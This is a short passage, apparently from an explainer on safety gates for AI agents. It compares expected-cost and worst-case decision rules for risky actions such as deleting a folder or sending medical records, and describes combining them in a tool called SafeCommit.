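The expected-cost rule gives the right answer for the cheap parcel, because a shop that sends thousands of them will do better by accepting a few losses. It also protects the folder, but only because someone supplied the 1% and the 1,000. The worst-case rule works without either figure, so it is more useful where nobody can sensibly put a number on the harm, such as sending medical records to a stranger. This holds only if the list of plausible situations includes the one in which the recipient is wrong.

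A gate can combine the two approaches. Wang and colleagues, for example, limit both the expected loss and the chance of serious harm. In the folder case, a limit on expected loss could stop the deletion even if a 1% risk were within the limit on probability. A developer using SafeCommit could keep a few catastrophic situations on every list, regardless of their scores, until a probe rules them out. The bound would still hold, because adding situations to the list can't remove the true one, but the agent would need more probes or decline to act more often.
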